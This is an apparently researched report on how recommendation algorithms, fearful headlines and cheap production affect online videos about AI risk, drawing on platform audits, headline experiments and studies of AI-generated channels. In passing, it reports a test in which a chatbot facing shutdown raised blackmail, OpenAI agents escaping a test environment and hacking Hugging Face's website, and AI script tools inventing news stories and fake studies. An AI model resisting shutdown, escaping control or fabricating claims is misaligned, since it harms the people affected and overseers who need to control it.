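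The arithmetic doesn't favour calm or accurate videos as such, because viewers can be completely satisfied with a video that is wrong. If A is alarmist and its viewers love it, it might also get a weight of 0.9, and it would then win by 360 to 324.

YouTube's engineers face the same trade-off with real videos. For long videos, recommendations from Ruining He and colleagues' model got 42% more clicks than those from the older model, but people watched for 28% less time per click. The minutes watched per recommendation shown therefore hardly changed (1.42 × 0.72 = 1.02). The new model is a large improvement only if it is judged by clicks rather than watch time.

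The user's response to the ranked videos is added to the record and to the data for the next round of training. This loop makes it hard to predict how a change to the system will affect recommendations. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), which compares six ways of bringing newer material into YouTube Music's recommendations, notes that the rest of the system adapts when people start seeing different items, which can strengthen or cancel the intended effect. Creators also adapt, for example by changing their titles, but a two-week test is too short to capture much of their response.

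### How quickly does a TikTok feed follow an interest?

On TikTok, people mostly watch whatever comes up in the "For You" feed rather than choosing from a list. In December 2021, TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long each user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The system may well have changed since.

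In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025; journal version February 2026), Baumann, Arora and colleagues measured how fast the feed responds. Between June and August 2024, they ran 42 bots, each with an assigned interest in gaming, food or both. They used a language model to check whether each video's description and hashtags matched the bot's interest. If they did, the bot liked the video, watched it again and followed its creator. It skipped other videos after watching 5% to 10% of them.

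The feed began to shift after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 93 for both interests together and 140 for food. Most bots reached that point within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming and 52% for food, so at least a third of the videos were about something else. The more a feed matched the bot's interest, the less varied its hashtags became. The matching videos also tended to be longer and have fewer likes.

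Few people like, rewatch and follow everything they see on a subject, so a person's feed would probably shift more slowly than a bot's. Baumann and colleagues also had no neutral accounts to compare with, because TikTok kept removing the bots given no interests. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real users in which TikTok personalised 30% to 50% of the videos they received, with likes and follows having the largest effect.

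TikTok doesn't treat every subject the way it treats harmless ones like gaming and food. In September 2025, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues trained accounts on videos about one disputed topic each, then let them browse for up to an hour a day (*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, 2026). The accounts kept watching videos that matched their topic and their side of the argument, as well as any cooking video that came up.

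Over 15 days, the eight accounts focused on US politics received a total of 5,117 political videos. The eight focused on the flat-earth theory received a total of 735 videos about it, and the eight focused on vaccines received 126 about vaccines. The eight climate accounts received six climate videos in total, and their feeds gradually filled with cooking videos.

Pecher and colleagues describe this as a neutralising effect on topics prone to misinformation. However, half of the climate accounts had trained on videos calling for action on climate change, so accurate videos disappeared along with misleading ones. The researchers doubt that popularity explains the pattern, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. But hashtag totals are a poor guide to how many suitable new videos were available that month, so a shortage could still be part of the explanation.

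### Does ranking by engagement favour anger?

It did on Twitter, at least in early 2023. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of them, plus the ten newest tweets from the accounts they followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. Because users had chosen whom to follow, the list of newest tweets shows roughly what their own choices would have given them.

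Tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much the tweets in the chronological list varied, and about half of one is a moderate difference. The algorithm's picks also expressed more anxiety (0.23), sadness (0.22) and hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the algorithm's picks made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

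Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list (−0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a misleading guide to which political tweets people wanted to see.

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. Users had said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, and the researchers built a new list from the ten that scored highest. The new list was happier than the algorithm's, and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan. But much of this change came from removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same.

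Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without adding to the bias towards the reader's own side. But the method had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. With millions of tweets available, it might find polite tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read.

This kind of ranking might show people fewer AI videos that frighten them for no reason. It could also let both sceptics and people terrified of extinction reject every video that challenges their view. Platforms already collect some stated preferences through surveys and buttons, although users don't always trust the buttons. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of the controls in TikTok's app, mentions users' reports that "Not Interested" doesn't stop similar videos from coming back.

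Milli and colleagues compared the two lists at a single moment, so they can't tell whether the feelings lasted. They cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which a different feed algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps after up to three months.

### Do recommendations lead people to extremes, or follow their choices?

According to the "rabbit hole" theory, YouTube leads people step by step from moderate videos to extreme ones. Some researchers have found recommendations that fit this theory and have traced users moving from moderate to extreme channels. Others have found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites, which suggests that they were looking for such content. Researchers can't easily settle the question by studying real viewers, because it is hard to separate the effect of recommendations from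 what viewers would have chosen anyway.

Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 artificial accounts to isolate the algorithm's role. They trained each account on 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. They judged a video's position by whether the people who tweeted it followed left-wing or right-wing public figures. After training, they recorded each account's homepage and then had the account follow YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 videos in a row.

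The homepages closely matched the accounts' training. The top recommendation was a very left-wing video for 58% of the very left-wing accounts, and a very right-wing one for 65.5% of the very right-wing accounts. But following the trail of recommendations barely made the videos more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts.

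Critics of YouTube can also cite the same audit. Recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Those shares are small, but a long trail includes many recommendations, and 36.1% of the accounts were recommended at least one such channel. "Problematic" is a broad label here, as the lists cover QAnon and white nationalist channels but also socialist and religious conservative ones. A headline could truthfully say that YouTube recommended problematic channels to more than a third of accounts, or that at least 97.5% of its recommendations were for channels not on the lists.

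This looks more like an algorithm that gives people what they already watch, plus an occasional fringe channel, than one that pushes moderates to the extremes. Unlike people, however, the bots accepted every recommendation. Somebody already drawn to conspiracy theories might click on the one fringe video in forty that others ignore, so the same recommendations could affect a few viewers a lot and most viewers hardly at all.

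#### Why audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their accounts. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) varied one choice at a time. They trained bots on 32 videos, either popular or obscure, and then played one more video as the starting point for recommendations. Changing that starting video altered the average popularity of the recommendations by 2.9 to 3.2 million views, more than changing all 32 training videos did (2.2 to 2.5 million).

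An audit that starts from a fringe video may therefore find far more fringe recommendations than one that starts from the evening news, even if the bots have identical histories. Audits that follow recommendations for more steps will also find more obscure videos, since the average recommended video had 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth.

Some shortcuts in bot studies seem harmless. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between bots with YouTube accounts and bots that only kept their browser cookies, or between watching a tenth of each video and watching all of it. This is reassuring about Haroon and colleagues' bots, which were not logged in and watched only 30 seconds of each training video. But Chandio and colleagues compared only a few trails for each setting, and did so before YouTube adopted its newer retrieval system.

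Auditors also test different things and don't always make this clear. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) covers France's 2022 presidential campaign with over 12,000 browsing sessions, each started in a browser without cookies. This design shows what YouTube offers a user with no viewing history who opens its news section, whereas Haroon and colleagues tested what it offers someone with a long history of watching partisan videos.

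*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings didn't stay valid for long. One study of the 2024 US election found that TikTok pushed even left-leaning accounts towards right-wing videos, while another found that it gave established users more of what they already agreed with. When Pecher and colleagues trained four accounts equally on both sides in January 2026, the feeds leaned clearly to the left. The researchers suggest this may partly reflect the news at the time.

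### What can audits of politics tell us about AI risk?

A search of preprints posted since 2025 found audits of recommendations about elections, vaccines and climate change, but none about AI risk. There may be one elsewhere, but for now any claim that YouTube or TikTok promotes or suppresses videos about AI doom is based on analogy with other topics.

The analogy suggests that somebody who watches several videos about AI risk will probably get more of them on YouTube, and quite possibly on TikTok, though the TikTok climate accounts show that this isn't guaranteed. There may also be fewer suitable videos to recommend, since existential risk made up only about 2% of the AI viewing in Andy Hall's sample. Emotional videos may have an advantage where a platform ranks mainly by engagement, but the strongest effect on Twitter was on anger between political camps, and it may not apply to a frightening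 interview with a computer scientist.

We can't tell from the audits whether recommendations about AI become more alarmist as a viewer follows them. Haroon and colleagues could place videos on a scale from left to right, but there is no equivalent scale for videos about AI risk. Scoring videos by the probability of extinction they mention wouldn't work, because a video can report a high estimate accurately. An auditor would have to check each video against its sources, which is slow for thousands of videos, although language models could do some of it.

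An audit could train one group of accounts on careful explainers, a second on alarmist videos and a third on dismissive ones, then start all of them from the same video. If the first group's feeds increasingly filled with alarmist videos but not dismissive ones, that would be evidence that the recommendations push viewers towards alarm. If each group mostly received more of what it had trained on, the main cause of an alarmist feed would be the viewer's own history. The researchers would also need data from real viewers, because a bot keeps following recommendations about human extinction when a person might lose interest.

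## Does fear win more attention than calm explanation?

Fear does not reliably win more attention, and its effect depends on the kind of attention. In experiments on one popular website, negative words in headlines slightly increased clicks, but words associated with fear reduced them. On TikTok, frightening videos about food got fewer views than other food videos, but viewers shared them more often and discussed them for longer. Most of this evidence concerns news and food, so it can only suggest how people respond to a frightening video about AI.

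### Do people click on frightening headlines?

The best-known evidence comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for viral headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. Because the story stayed the same, a difference in clicks should reflect the headline.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of Upworthy's headline tests, covering 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click-through rate of only 1.39%. At that rate, a headline shown 100,000 times would get about 1,390 clicks, and one more negative word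 would raise that to about 1,422.

Rewriting the whole headline could affect clicks far more. In one test, a headline about rape at work had a click-through rate of 0.92%. The alternative, a request for 12 minutes of time from people who support the troops, had a rate of 0.21%.

Robertson and colleagues expected words linked to anger, fear and sadness to attract clicks. Sad words did, but a one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of fear words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. The result for anger was inconclusive. The study therefore supports the claim that negative language attracts clicks, but counts against the claim that fearful language does.

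However, the researchers measured fear by looking up words in a list, and a headline can be frightening without using any of them. For example, "You have two years left" would alarm most readers but uses only ordinary words.

The main result has held up in two checks. Matias (2024), who helped publish Upworthy's data, reported that 22% of the tests might not have been properly randomized. For about six months, a caching fault had probably caused the website to show everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson's team left out the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

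Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original figures, then used two language models to judge the meaning of each headline instead of counting words. With this method, negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive headlines no longer got fewer clicks.

The target of a negative headline may matter more than the negativity. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, which also uses Upworthy's tests, reports that negative language raised clicks by 4.3% on its own and by 9.9% when combined with language about group identity. Negativity about groups the reader doesn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for the reader's own groups. If this carries over to AI, "Tech billionaires are gambling with your life" might get more clicks than "Advanced AI could be dangerous",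 because it names a culprit as well as a danger.

#### Does this hold on other websites?

All of these results come from one website between 2013 and 2015, and the effect doesn't seem to be general. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms. Negative wording had no effect on average because it helped on some platforms and hurt on others. Neither the content nor the structure of the platforms explained the difference.

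Five further experiments, with 8,369 participants in total, suggest that the effect of negative wording depends on what readers want. One pair of headlines was "NASA Details Upcoming 2028 Mission to Mars in Public Briefing" and "Critics Slam NASA's Reckless Mars Plan Amid Public Anxiety". *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports that people looking for credible news tended to see negative wording as manipulative, which made them less interested in reading the story. The same wording could make the story more appealing to people who wanted entertainment. Participants rated how likely they were to read each story, which is weaker evidence than real clicks.

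This may explain the Upworthy results, since a website known for viral stories probably attracted many people looking for entertainment. It also suggests that a frightening title can affect both who watches a video and how many people watch it. "AI WILL KILL US ALL" may attract viewers who enjoy a scare and put off the sceptics an AI safety group most wants to persuade.

### Can one word turn a failed video into a hit?

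Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. By his account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the video flopped at first. He then found another detail deep in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views.

The new title may well have helped, but we can't tell how much, because nobody knows how many views the video would have had under the old one. YouTube sometimes starts recommending a video long after its release, perhaps because the subject is back in the news. Creators also tend to change titles when a video is doing unusually badly, and some of those videos would have recovered anyway. If twenty creators changed a word in their titles and only one video became popular, we would probably hear only about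 that one.

The 2.3% effect from Upworthy isn't applicable here because it comes from adding a negative word, whereas Spartz replaced one negative word with another. It also leaves out the recommender system's response. Suppose a new title raises a video's click-through rate from 4% to 5%. If YouTube shows the video a million times either way, the video gets 50,000 clicks instead of 40,000. But if YouTube responds to the higher rate by showing it ten million times, the video gets 500,000. A modest effect on each viewer can lead to a large difference in views, provided people also keep watching after they click.

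A fair test would show both titles during the same period to randomly chosen viewers. YouTube has a tool for this, which lets a creator enter up to three titles or thumbnails and shows them to different groups of viewers for up to two weeks. It then picks the version with the largest share of watch time, or reports no clear winner. Because the tool compares watch time rather than clicks, the "murder" title could get more clicks and still lose if viewers felt misled and left early.

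Even this test wouldn't fully settle the question of the 10 million views, because the tool compares versions of a video while YouTube is recommending all of them. It can't show how widely YouTube would have recommended the video under the old title alone. To find out, a researcher would have to repeat the swap on many videos and assign the frightening word at random.

### Do people share and discuss frightening things more?

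Fear and anger did not increase clicks on Upworthy, but they seem to matter more in studies of sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because clicking is private, whereas sharing something tells other people what we care about.

The evidence on sharing is mixed. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found that Facebook and Twitter users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles from four American and British news sites. But *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) found no clear difference in shares across about 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts. For political news, the gaps were 17% and 18%.

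Both findings could be right. Talaga and colleagues studied responses to news organisations' own posts, while the 1.91 figure covers links that users posted. News organisations put only some of their articles on Facebook, and they may leave out the kind of bad news that readers would have shared. Unlike Upworthy, neither team could assign tone at random. Negative posts are often about different events from positive ones, so part of any gap may come from the events rather than the tone.

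#### Frightening food videos on TikTok

*Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (Shin, Chaudhary and colleagues, October 2026), the study closest to online alarmism, compares frightening TikTok videos about food and nutrition with other TikTok videos on the same subjects. A language model labelled each of 97,234 videos "Fear" or "Non-Fear" based on signs such as the words "toxic" and "poison", urgency and hints of a hidden truth.

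Responsible reports of product recalls counted as "Non-Fear", even though a recall can be alarming. The "Fear" group is therefore closer to alarmist content than to alarming content in general. However, the labels depend on tone and wording, not on whether each claim matches its sources.

| Measure | Fear videos | Other food videos |
|---|---|---|
| Median views | 1,033 | 2,741 |
| Median shares per 10,000 views | 14.2 | 6.1 |
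| Median time until half the comments had arrived | 1.82 days | 1.03 days |
| Comments expressing anger | 21.9% | 14.0% |
| Comments expressing fear | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Replies that correct a health claim | 13.9% | 4.4% |
| Replies that add to the alarm | 9.1% | 1.0% |

After adjusting for views, video length, year and search terms, Shin and colleagues found that viewers shared fear videos 1.7 to 2.1 times as often per view as other food videos. Fear videos also took 1.6 times as long to receive half their comments. But they may not get more shares in total. Multiplying median views by median shares per view gives about 1.5 shares for a typical fear video (1,033 × 0.00142) and 1.7 for another food video (2,741 × 0.00061). This is a rough calculation, because the video with the median number of views needn't have the median share rate.

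Some of the differences may come from who makes these videos. When Shin and colleagues compared fear videos with other videos by the same creators, the sharing advantage fell to 1.22 times and the difference in discussion length was no longer statistically significant. They also didn't know how many followers each creator had, so fear videos may get fewer views because less popular creators make them. On the other hand, human annotators disagreed with roughly a third of the model's fear labels. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller.

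The comments suggest that frightening people doesn't reliably win them over. Viewers of fear videos were much more likely to express anger or disgust than fear, and the threads contained more corrections as well as more alarm. A creator who treats comments as a sign of agreement could be badly mistaken.

I am cautious about applying the sharing result to AI. Someone who believes a warning about a breakfast cereal can forward it to a relative, who can stop buying the cereal right away. A warning about superintelligence gives most people nothing that practical to do, though it might still spread for other reasons, such as anger at AI companies.

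None of these researchers measured how long people watched, even though watch time strongly affects what YouTube recommends. A calm explainer could get fewer clicks than a frightening video but hold its viewers for longer, and we don't have the data to tell how often this happens.

### Which AI videos get the most views?

*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* compares the words in the titles and descriptions of 157 YouTube videos about AI with the videos' views, likes and comments. Practical and entertaining uses of AI did well, and words such as "Lego", "animation", "games" and "crazier" were associated with higher numbers. Technical words such as "neural" and "reinforcement", and speculative ones such as "implications" and "potential", were associated with fewer subscribers and a lower overall popularity score.

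The list of successful words also included "scared", "escape" and "conscious", so this doesn't clearly show that fun beats fear. A second successful group, which included "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "unregulated", seems to have drawn on debates about how AI is changing the world. Videos that raised ethical or existential risks were also fairly common in the sample, with 23 of them compared with 13 in the category for optimism about AI.

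The correlations can't show that any of these words caused people to watch. A single very popular video could make every word in its title look successful. The list includes "Monopoly", "auctioning", "strategies" and "classic", which look like words from one video about AI playing a board game. The sample also contained 2,001 different keywords, so an ordinary statistical test would flag about 100 of them (5%) by chance.

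Another problem is that the sample included only videos that already scored highly for views, likes, comments and subscribers, so it can't show what separates successful videos from failures. It also left out tutorials and how-to guides, an obvious kind of practical content. And views depend partly on a channel's existing audience, so a channel with millions of subscribers can get more views for a dull video on a harmless topic than a new channel gets for an excellent one about extinction.

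ControlAI's experience shows how much an existing audience matters. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on the campaign group's own YouTube channel got a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. Both carried warnings about AI, so the warning alone can't explain the difference.

### Why did one resignation post get over 100 million views?

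Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026 reached far more people than those by Jan Leike in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma in February 2026. Two days later, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported more than 100 million views, and that same afternoon *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported over 150 million. Both articles appeared in Fortune, but Axios also reported more than 110 million, so there is little doubt about the scale.

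The view counts for the earlier posts, 6.1 million for Leike's and one million for Sharma's, are less certain. Lichtenberg's article is the only source for both, and Fortune's journalists used generative AI to help research it, although an editor checked the result.

If the figures are right, Sharma's post is a fairer comparison with Coxon's than Leike's is, because both counts date from about two days after posting. Those two counts differ by at least a factor of 100. Lichtenberg also refers to "over 100 million accounts on X", but one account can view a post several times.

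Fear may have helped Coxon's post to spread. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but the line he quotes from it, about OpenAI's safety culture taking "a backseat to shiny products", is much less scary. However, Sharma's claim that "the world is in peril" was frightening too, and it reached perhaps a hundredth as many people as Coxon's post.

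Many other things were different in September. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Coxon gave interviews the same day, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. He had also given up his Anthropic shares, so it was harder to accuse him of profiting from the company he was criticising.

The post doesn't seem to have drawn attention because of detailed evidence. Forlini complains that it contained no documents or specific incidents, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

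#### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg suggests that the post may have set off an availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a belief that spreads because people keep hearing it. People tend to judge a danger as more likely when examples come to mind easily, and repetition makes examples easier to recall. Convinced people then repeat the warning, so others hear it more often. Some may also repeat it to avoid looking careless or out of touch.

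A related idea, the information cascade, shows how this can happen even if everybody reasons sensibly. Suppose people are deciding whether an AI system is dangerous, and each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three. The first two people publicly say that it is dangerous. The third has a hunch that it is safe, but agrees with the others because two hunches outweigh one. Everybody who comes later can reason the same way, so a thousand people may call the system dangerous even though only the first two have added any information.

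In this example, when the first two people agree, they are wrong one time in five, because the chance that both are right is 4/9 and the chance that both are wrong is 1/9. The arithmetic would be the same if the first two had said that the system was safe, and a thousand people might then be repeating a reassurance instead of a warning.

A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The 100 million views don't make Coxon's warning more credible than Sharma's, but calling the reaction a cascade doesn't refute the warning. Some of the support came from people with their own information. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", which should be stronger evidence than a stranger's repost. But Benton and Hubinger work at the same company and probably rely on much of the same information, so they aren't fully independent witnesses.

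#### Was the public already uneasy?

The main rival explanation is that people were ready to listen when Coxon posted. Lichtenberg points to growing opposition to data centres. Polls moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres quickly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices.

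This may explain why politicians from both American parties responded so quickly, but it explains the number of views less well. Sharma's post appeared in February, just as opinion on data centres was turning, and got about a million views. Public unease probably grew between February and September, but not a hundredfold. People can also be angry about their electricity bills without believing that AI could kill everyone.

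A more direct cause, which Forlini mentions, is that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who took Coxon more seriously after that were responding to new evidence that AI systems can evade control, rather than to repetition or a general bad mood.

Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, published a blog post about his own concerns for humanity in the same week, a few days before Forlini's article appeared. His warning is roughly comparable to Coxon's, since the public was just as uneasy and the Hugging Face incident just as recent, and Pachocki was more senior. Yet Forlini describes Coxon's message as perhaps the first to truly break into the mainstream.

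Unease alone probably doesn't explain why Coxon's post spread so widely, because Pachocki's post didn't spread as far, although a blog post is also harder to share than a short post on X, and a resignation makes a better story. I think the most likely explanation is that unease and the hacking incident gave Coxon a receptive audience, and a cascade then carried his post much further than other warnings the same audience could have read.

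## What do creators earn, and how does cheap production affect quality?

The best recent estimate is that a YouTube channel earns about $2 in advertising for every 1,000 views, though short clips may earn far less. At that rate, a video that cost $3 to make breaks even after 1,500 views, while one that cost $30,000 needs 15 million. A frightening title might help either video, but the cheaper one can make a profit from a much smaller audience.

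### Where does the money come from?

YouTube sells advertising and passes part of the money to channels in its Partner Program. These channels can also sell memberships and merchandise, and viewers can pay them during live streams.

TikTok's reward scheme pays creators by the view. In its trial phase, the scheme covered only videos longer than a minute and counted a view only if the user watched for more than five seconds, according to PC Gamer's *TikTok is becoming swamped with AI-generated conspiracy theory content*. Those conditions favour a startling opening followed by padding. Outsiders estimated the pay at $4 to $8 per 1,000 views, but that figure is old and TikTok gave no exact rates.

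An ordinary sponsor, such as a headphone company, usually pays a fixed fee for a mention, so the creator gets the money even if few people watch the video. Campaign groups and AI companies also pay for some videos about AI. Loyal viewers may contribute a few dollars a month through memberships or a site such as Patreon.

The $2 figure comes from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a video-editing company that looked up popular AI slop channels in October 2025. Bandar Apna Dost, a channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year. That is $2.05 per 1,000 views, assuming nearly all the views came within a year. The same calculation gives $2.00 for Three Minutes Wisdom, a channel on which cute pets defeat wild animals.

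This agreement is weak evidence because Kapwing took the earnings from Social Blade, a website that estimates income by applying an average rate to a channel's views. Dividing those earnings by the views therefore mostly gives back the rate that Social Blade assumed. Kapwing also doesn't know whether YouTube paid these channels at all.

One creator's account suggests that the real rate for short clips is much lower. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a student in the Philippines, makes AI videos about a kitten and its muscular father. He told NPR that his best month brought in $9,000, according to Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. His channel had nearly 500 million views, which would be worth about $1 million at $2 per 1,000. Even if he had earned $9,000 every month for two years, the total would be $216,000, or about 43 cents per 1,000 views. Some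 of his views may have come before he could earn from them, so this is only a rough check on the $2 figure.

### How many views does a video need?

The number of views a video needs to break even is its cost divided by the income per 1,000 views, multiplied by 1,000. The table uses assumed costs of $30,000 for a researched explainer, mostly in wages, and $3 for an automated video. The lowest income rate is close to the estimate from Garilao's channel, and the highest is the middle of the old TikTok range.

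| Income per 1,000 views | Views needed by the explainer | Views needed by the automated video |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 75 million | 7,500 |
| $2 | 15 million | 1,500 |
| $6 | 5 million | 500 |

The $3 cost leaves out the maker's time. Garilao spends one or two hours on each clip, and says $9,000 is more than he could expect to earn in a year in an entry-level job. If his time is worth $4.50 an hour, a clip that takes an hour and a half costs $9.75 and needs 4,875 views at $2 per 1,000 to break even. The explainer still needs about 3,000 times as many.

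Other income makes the explainer much more realistic. If a sponsor pays $15,000 and members contribute $5,000, advertising has to cover only $10,000, though that still takes 5 million views at the middle rate. The most popular video from AI in Context, the channel run by 80,000 Hours, passed 10 million views, which would bring in about $20,000 at the same rate. It may have earned more, since long videos can carry more advertisements. As a nonprofit, 80,000 Hours doesn't need its videos to make a profit.

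Explainers and automated videos need the same number of views per dollar spent to break even. A $30,000 explainer needs 15 million views, and the 10,000 automated videos that the same money buys need 15 million in total. But the maker of the automated videos can see which ones succeed and copy those, whereas the explainer's makers spend all their money before they find out whether anyone wants to watch.

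### How do automated channels work?

A channel's owner first looks for a subject that already draws viewers. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online manipulation, covers 26 channels that published political videos in English and Russian. In summer and autumn 2025, several of them concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan. They then switched to Ukraine at about the same time, and some later moved on to Iran. The researchers think the owners were testing which conflict got the most engagement.

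A language model then writes the script. Some channel owners evidently didn't read its output, because they left its suggestions for further edits in the published video descriptions. A synthetic voice narrates, and five of the channels added an AI-generated newsreader behind a desk. Image generators make the thumbnails and banners, sometimes with garbled text.

The owners also upload in bulk and reuse material. DFRLab found videos on one channel that still carried another channel's branding. The 26 channels had over 1.8 billion views in total, but some were years old and had probably changed purpose, so part of that total may come from earlier material. The smallest channel had 13 subscribers, but a small audience hardly matters when each video costs so little to make.

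Some account owners also sell their methods. Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed Xiaonan, who started making AI videos after an internet company laid him off. He runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each, and said he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok in one month. He also charges for access to his best prompts, headlines and hashtags. Many of his students are housewives, college students or people without jobs. Other creators take popular videos from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and add AI narration in several languages. They may run dozens of accounts, each for a different country.

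Some cheap channels use human presenters. *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, September 2026) described channels that hired actors to read scripts while posing as independent political commentators. Knowing how to spot synthetic faces would not have helped viewers identify these channels.

#### What happens to accuracy?

Cheap production makes errors more likely because checking facts takes time, and the maker earns the same from a view whether or not the video is accurate. The war channels mixed real news with invented events, such as a Russian attack that completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Both kinds of story had the same calm narration and visual style, so viewers couldn't tell them apart by how professional they seemed.

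Some false claims may be accidental. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* covers 42 channels that posed as Canadian news outlets in 2025. Seventeen of their videos raised suspicions about the vote in Vancouver South, a district that no longer existed under that name. The researchers suggest that the AI writing the scripts may have made up the story. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues* describes health videos aimed at older people in which AI generates the script, pictures and voice, and the cited studies are fake.

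Cheap videos can also draw viewers away from carefully researched ones. 404 Media reports that AI-generated history videos, many over three hours long, are drowning out work that historians and anthropologists spend weeks or months researching and fact-checking. The same could happen to explainers about AI risk, since a long list of dramatic predictions is easy to generate and hard for most viewers to check.

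AI tools don't have to lower quality, because a researcher who uses them for animation or editing could spend the savings on checking more sources. But that researcher still has higher costs than a creator who skips the checking, and advertising alone doesn't cover the difference.

### How much AI slop do new users see?

In two tests by Kapwing, AI slop made up 21% of the videos on a new YouTube Shorts feed and 59% of those on a new TikTok feed. In October 2025, its staff opened a YouTube account and classified the first 500 Shorts. They counted 104 AI-generated videos and put 165 in the looser category of "brainrot", meaning compulsive or nonsensical videos. For Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, they repeated the exercise on TikTok in May 2026 and counted 294 slop videos out of 500, but the heading above this result gives the figure as one in three.

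Kapwing sells video-editing software, so it benefits from the publicity. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* points out that it also has a commercial interest in videos made by people. Kapwing's staff classified every video by hand. On TikTok, they counted any video with obvious AI visuals as slop, even though Kapwing defines slop as careless and low-quality. That count would include a careful explainer with AI-generated illustrations but might miss an explainer with a fluent AI-written script and ordinary footage.

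Each test also used only one account. TikTok's feed can start to reflect a bot's programmed interests after fewer than 100 videos, so a 500-video session may not show what TikTok recommends to a new user. If the person counting watched suspicious videos for longer to decide whether they were AI, TikTok could have recommended more of them as a result. The seven months between the tests further weaken the comparison between platforms.

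Kapwing's other counts suggest that the share of AI slop varies widely between samples. Of the 15,000 channels in its lists of each country's top 100, 278 were AI slop, according to Daily Dot. That is under 2%, although those channels had 63 billion views in total. Kapwing also checked TikTok videos featured under popular hashtags, and classified 35% of those in science and education as slop, compared with 1.3% in fashion. The science figure is probably more relevant to someone looking for an explainer about AI.

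### Do automated channels cover AI risk?

Slop channels about AI risk may well exist, but the documented cases concern other subjects. Several searches of news reports and research found no confirmed fake speech by Geoffrey Hinton and no confirmed slop channel about AI risk, though the searches were too limited to rule out either. Any claim that such channels are common therefore rests on anecdotes or on comparisons with other topics.

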